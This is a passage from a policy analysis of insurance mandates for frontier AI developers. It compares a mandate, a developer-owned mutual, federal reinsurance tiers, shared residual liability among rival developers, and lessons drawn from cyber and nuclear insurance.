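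The bottom of the range would require $600 million of cover per developer, which insurers might conceivably provide. The top would require $1 billion each, twice the $500 million at which Trout starts to expect trouble. Even $500 million for each of the five developers, or $2.5 billion in total, may be too optimistic, because the same insurers would have to cover all five and might count them as one risk. But the $500 million figure is only a rough impression from 2025, and insurers could have changed their minds since.

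The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published a more confident estimate in 2026, in a paper that also has Trout as lead author. Under this estimate, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurance markets but not exceed their capacity. Both estimates can be right, because insurers might be able to pay $20 billion across thousands of policies and still refuse to promise $2 billion to one developer.

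Trout's narrow mandate would need at least $10 billion of combined cover for five developers. If insurers supplied $500 million for each, $7.5 billion would remain uncovered. Catastrophe bonds could in principle fill the gap, since $7.5 billion is about 11% of the present catastrophe bond market. But the developer-sponsored bonds that Reti and Weil propose would not satisfy a rule that cover must come from highly rated insurers. An insurer or mutual would have to sell the policies and sponsor the bonds itself.

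Trout wants the law to let AI development continue even if nobody will sell the required insurance. He would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. Such an association is a pool that regulators can make insurers join to cover a risk they would otherwise avoid. Trout expects it to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses. He compares it to the nuclear insurers' pool, but those insurers were already offering cover before Congress passed the mandate. The nuclear case is therefore weak evidence that forcing insurers to provide cover can get them to offer limits they consider too high.

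### Who would pay for a $10 billion catastrophe

Suppose one of five developers causes $10 billion of damage, courts hold it liable, and it can pay only $4 billion from its own assets. The table shows how the money would flow, in billions of dollars. Trout suggested the $2 billion limit, and the other amounts are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Developer at fault | Rival developers | Private insurers | Government | Unpaid |
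|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Trout's mandate with a joint underwriting association | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Trout's mandate with a mutual | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Stetler's three tiers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Friedman's shared liability | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results depend heavily on the developer's wealth. A developer with as much cash as Anthropic could pay the whole $10 billion without insurance. Under Trout's mandate, it would still owe $8 billion after the insurer paid.

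### A mutual that developers own

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (September 2026) proposed that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual. They think courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage AI risk, and that most lawsuits end in a settlement between lawyers instead of an expert investigation. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool their safety research.

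Earlier in the year, Trout described the mutual as a nonprofit whose members would pay premiums based on their risk and level of activity. No single member would control the board. US antitrust law exempts insurers from many of its rules, but the mutual still could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. Members could lend it their engineers, as nuclear companies do with their own safety body, giving it expertise that ordinary insurers are short of.

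In the table, the mutual has already collected $1.5 billion in equal premiums from its five members and bought $500 million of reinsurance. If the annual premium were 10% of a $2 billion limit, each member would pay $200 million a year, and the $1.5 billion would take at least a year and a half to collect. Until then, members would have to promise extra payments after a loss, as shipowners do in their mutual insurance clubs.

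Most of this money would stay within the AI industry. The GovAI paper argues that the mutual should work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers but cannot expect them to supply most of its capacity. A developers' mutual could therefore satisfy a $10 billion mandate while doing little to create the private market Reti and Weil have in mind.

A mutual's value as a safety body is easier to defend. Each member could lose hundreds of millions of dollars through another's mistake and would have engineers able to recognise such mistakes. But developers guard their methods closely, and an honest incident review might reveal to members how a rival trains its models. Five members could also agree to be lenient with one another, even though none controlled the board. Trout's proposed threat of a more expensive alternative is meant to get developers to form a mutual, but it would not guarantee that the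 mutual was strict.

### Private cover, an industry pool and federal reinsurance

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, the industry would run a pool for recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. The proposal draws on nuclear and terrorism cover, crop and flood insurance, and medical malpractice insurance. Stetler wants to stabilise the private market without creating a licensing system that would require regulators to predict which models are dangerous.

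How the tiers split a loss matters more than how many tiers there are. In the table, a private policy covers the full $10 billion, but the insurer keeps only the first $500 million and the government reinsures the rest. The pool pays nothing because the loss is catastrophic. Taxpayers bear $9.5 billion unless the law lets the government recover it later, as the terrorism programme does.

Under the federal backstop that Allen supports, the industry pool would cover large losses instead, so it would pay the same $9.5 billion and the government would pay nothing. If five developers split that equally, each would pay $1.9 billion. Two laws could therefore both include private insurance, an industry pool and a federal backstop, yet make different parties pay for the same accident.

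Stetler's approach would attract insurers more easily because it protects them from the worst losses, but that protection would also weaken their reason to prevent those losses. An insurer whose losses are capped at $500 million gains nothing from a safeguard that reduces a $10 billion disaster to $5 billion, whereas taxpayers save $5 billion. The government would have to charge for the reinsurance or attach safety conditions to it. Stetler's proposal includes eligibility rules that can change over time, which could impose such conditions if officials knew what to require.

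### Making rivals pay a bankrupt developer's damages

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the other frontier developers pay whatever a liable developer could not. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated by a formula from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. Under similar arrangements in US states, surviving insurers contribute to the unpaid claims of an insurer that fails.

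In the example, four rivals together owe $6 billion. If the formula assigned them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the risk, they would pay $2.4 billion, $1.8 billion, $1.2 billion and $600 million. Friedman expects developers facing such bills to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on outside audits. He would exempt these agreements from antitrust law if necessary.

The formula would use computing power, model size and revenue to set each developer's share. These are easy to measure, but a developer could strengthen its safeguards without changing any of them, and that alone wouldn't reduce its share. It could reduce its share by becoming smaller, so the rule would discourage risky activity more than carelessness.

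To limit moral hazard, Friedman prefers making the developer at fault spend everything it has before rivals pay. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or hand the developer's staff and technology to a less careful company. Alternatives include having rivals pay above a fixed threshold and requiring the developer to repay them later. These would keep the developer in business but make a disaster less costly to its owners.

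Shared liability does not itself bring in outside money, though it could create demand for insurance. Developers might form a mutual to protect themselves from one another's disasters, as many of the largest American law firms have done for malpractice claims. Friedman would also let ordinary catastrophe insurance pay first. Trout's $2 billion policy from outside insurers would then reduce the rivals' bill from $6 billion to $4 billion. Friedman's rule would still have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable.

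### The data, models and standards insurers would need

The GovAI paper's eight-part programme for insurers has dozens of co-authors, including Kvist and Dattani, employees of several insurers, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They did not all endorse every claim. Three parts matter most for underwriting:

- **Data.** Insurers would pool public reports of AI incidents with their customers' private records and claims. American anaesthetists did this with malpractice claims and used the results to develop safer practices. Deaths and premiums fell, and insurers offered more cover.
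- **Models.** Insurers would work out which of their policies could fail together, since three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. The paper also wants the Federal Insurance Office and others to commission disaster scenarios, much as Carpenter's article for AI Frontiers does.
- **Standards.** Auditors would check AI systems against specific requirements, which would speed up underwriting and help courts decide whether a company had been careful.

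These parts depend on one another. For example, an insurer might exclude losses that begin with a fault in another company's model. It could enforce the exclusion only if the customer's system kept logs showing where the fault began, and customers might not keep them unless a standard required it. No insurer wants to pay for all the parts alone, because its competitors would benefit too.

Ordinary insurance statistics will not be enough, because claims can take a year or more to affect prices, and the models will have changed by then. The paper proposes that insurers test each system and use the results in place of some of the missing loss history. This should work better for pricing the mistakes of an agent that issues refunds than for pricing catastrophes. An insurer can send the agent thousands of requests and count its errors, but testing cannot show how often criminals will try to misuse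 a model.

For that reason, the paper treats agent insurance as a trial run for insuring developers themselves. Catastrophe insurers would have very few customers and could spend more on inspecting each one. The paper outlines a layered arrangement that could include a mutual, catastrophe bonds, clearer liability rules and a government backstop. Governments could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons. Private testers could not produce this evidence.

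The paper leaves a full treatment of catastrophe cover to later work. If the agent market has to reach the paper's 2030 target first, developers may not get billions of dollars of private catastrophe cover until the 2030s.

### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that AI insurers will make developers safer, because cyber insurers did little to improve security. Trout quotes their view that insurers are unlikely to price AI cover "in ways that encourage firms to reduce those risks". Cyber insurers struggled to measure how secure a particular company was. By Trout's account, the two scholars expect AI insurers to rely on cruder signs of risk, such as a company's size and industry. A careful developer would then pay almost as much for cover as a careless one of the same size.

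Lukasz Szpruch, a co-author of the GovAI paper, has reached similar conclusions about the cyber insurance market. According to techUK (2026), a British technology trade association, he found that insurers relied on superficial surveys and that customers often chose the insurer that asked the fewest questions. The threat of lawsuits also made companies reluctant to share information about breaches. Trout reports that some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from giving their findings to the customer, because the findings could become evidence of negligence.

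Trout's reply on prices relies on loss ratios (claims divided by premiums), which insurers usually aim to keep at 40–60%. In 2017, the year of the costly WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, the ratio for American cyber insurance was only 32.4%. Even the worst-hit insurers of large and complex cyber risks rarely had ratios above about 130% and usually recovered within two years. Trout blames the later surge in claims on the pandemic.

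These figures show that cyber insurers have mostly charged enough to stay profitable. The complaint about security could still be right, since an insurer can make money by charging careful and careless customers the same high price. Insurers may also have mispriced catastrophes, because an insurer exposed to a once-in-a-century disaster could report low loss ratios for decades before going bankrupt.

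Nuclear power is a better precedent for rare disasters. Insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study put it at once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, the insurers were much closer. Their accuracy is impressive, but this is only one case.

Trout argues that even crude premiums would improve security. If a developer had to pay more whenever it trained larger models or served more users, it would have a reason to slow down. Insurers can also refuse to cover customers that lack certain safeguards. Cyber insurers now commonly require multi-factor authentication, and some scan customers' systems continuously instead of sending an annual questionnaire. These changes suggest that insurers can learn, though cyber insurers took many years to make them.

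The critics' evidence also comes from cyber insurers, which compete for thousands of customers, whereas Trout wants one specialist insurer or mutual to cover a handful of developers. Schwarcz, one of the critics, acknowledged in earlier work with Kenneth Abraham that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. Cyber insurance is therefore strong evidence against a broad mandate but weaker evidence against Trout's narrower one.

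### Losses too large to affect the premium

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) also supports compulsory insurance but expects less from it in the worst cases. An insurer's premium depends only on the losses it would have to pay. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year and the policy limit is $2 billion, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year, whether the disaster would cost $2 billion or $16 trillion, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States. The premium would fall if a developer made the disaster less likely, but not if it made the disaster smaller, unless the damage fell below $2 billion.

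Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep direct public oversight of the most extreme risks. He argues that insurance would still help indirectly, because better security against model theft, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring reduce ordinary losses as well as extreme ones. The Hugging Face break-in fits his argument, since OpenAI's containment failed and the same failure could have done far more harm with a more dangerous model. But some safeguards against extreme losses, such as screening requests for help with viruses, prevent few of the claims an insurer sees in a normal year.

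Weil's design would be easier to adjust than a three-year bond. The policy would last a year and cover everything the developer does. The insurer would review the price if the developer began a much larger training run or decided to let anyone download the model. Renegotiating a bond would be harder because it would involve dozens of investors instead of one insurer.

### Whether a mandate would halt development

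A law that required $2 billion of cover could stop a developer from operating if no insurer sold that cover. Weil is not worried about developers that cannot afford their premiums, because a high price may mean their plans are too dangerous to be worth pursuing. Trout is more worried about cover that nobody offers. A halt would then be weak evidence of danger, because insurers also avoid risks they merely do not understand.

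Nuclear plants had to buy only as much insurance as the market would sell. A similar rule for AI would let developers keep working, but it might leave the coverage limit near $500 million for years. Lawmakers who wanted more coverage would have to set up a mutual, an insurers' pool or a public backstop before the full requirement took effect.

### Whether it would protect the largest developers

Trout warns that a badly designed mandate could give rich companies another advantage. At an annual premium of 6–10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $120–200 million a year, more than Cohere's annualised revenue in mid-2025. The narrow mandate might exempt a company of that size because it is not at the frontier, but the company would face the full cost as soon as it caught up.

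Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. This would help a small company that trains modest models, but not a start-up with one very capable model, unless the law let it carry too little insurance for the harm it could cause. Barring captive insurers would at least make Google buy cover in the same market as its smaller rivals.

A mutual creates a different problem because its first members would write the standards for later members. They could set expensive requirements that a newcomer would struggle to meet, without openly refusing it membership. A public regulator would probably need to approve the entry rules and hear appeals.

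### Whether insurers would displace regulators

Some people fear that governments will stop building their own expertise if insurers seem to have AI under control. Allen acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to let private companies set safety standards, since voters did not choose them and they need not consider the public interest. He answers that comprehensive federal rules often fail to pass or are out of date when they do. That is a good reason to use insurers where government is slow, but insurers cannot replace public rules about harms they will never pay for.

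Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other. Car insurers funded crash research and then lobbied governments to require airbags. The threat of tougher laws can also push an industry to regulate itself better. Both effects depend on a government that can act, so a mandate would work best if regulators kept enough staff to question the insurers' judgements.

Insurers might also use their influence to weaken liability law, since they profit when court awards are lower than they expected. Trout points out that victims' lawyers lobby too, and that courts may award more when a defendant is insured. A study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. But a monopoly AI insurer would have more at stake in each law than a typical insurer did then, and its customers would include some of the world's richest companies.
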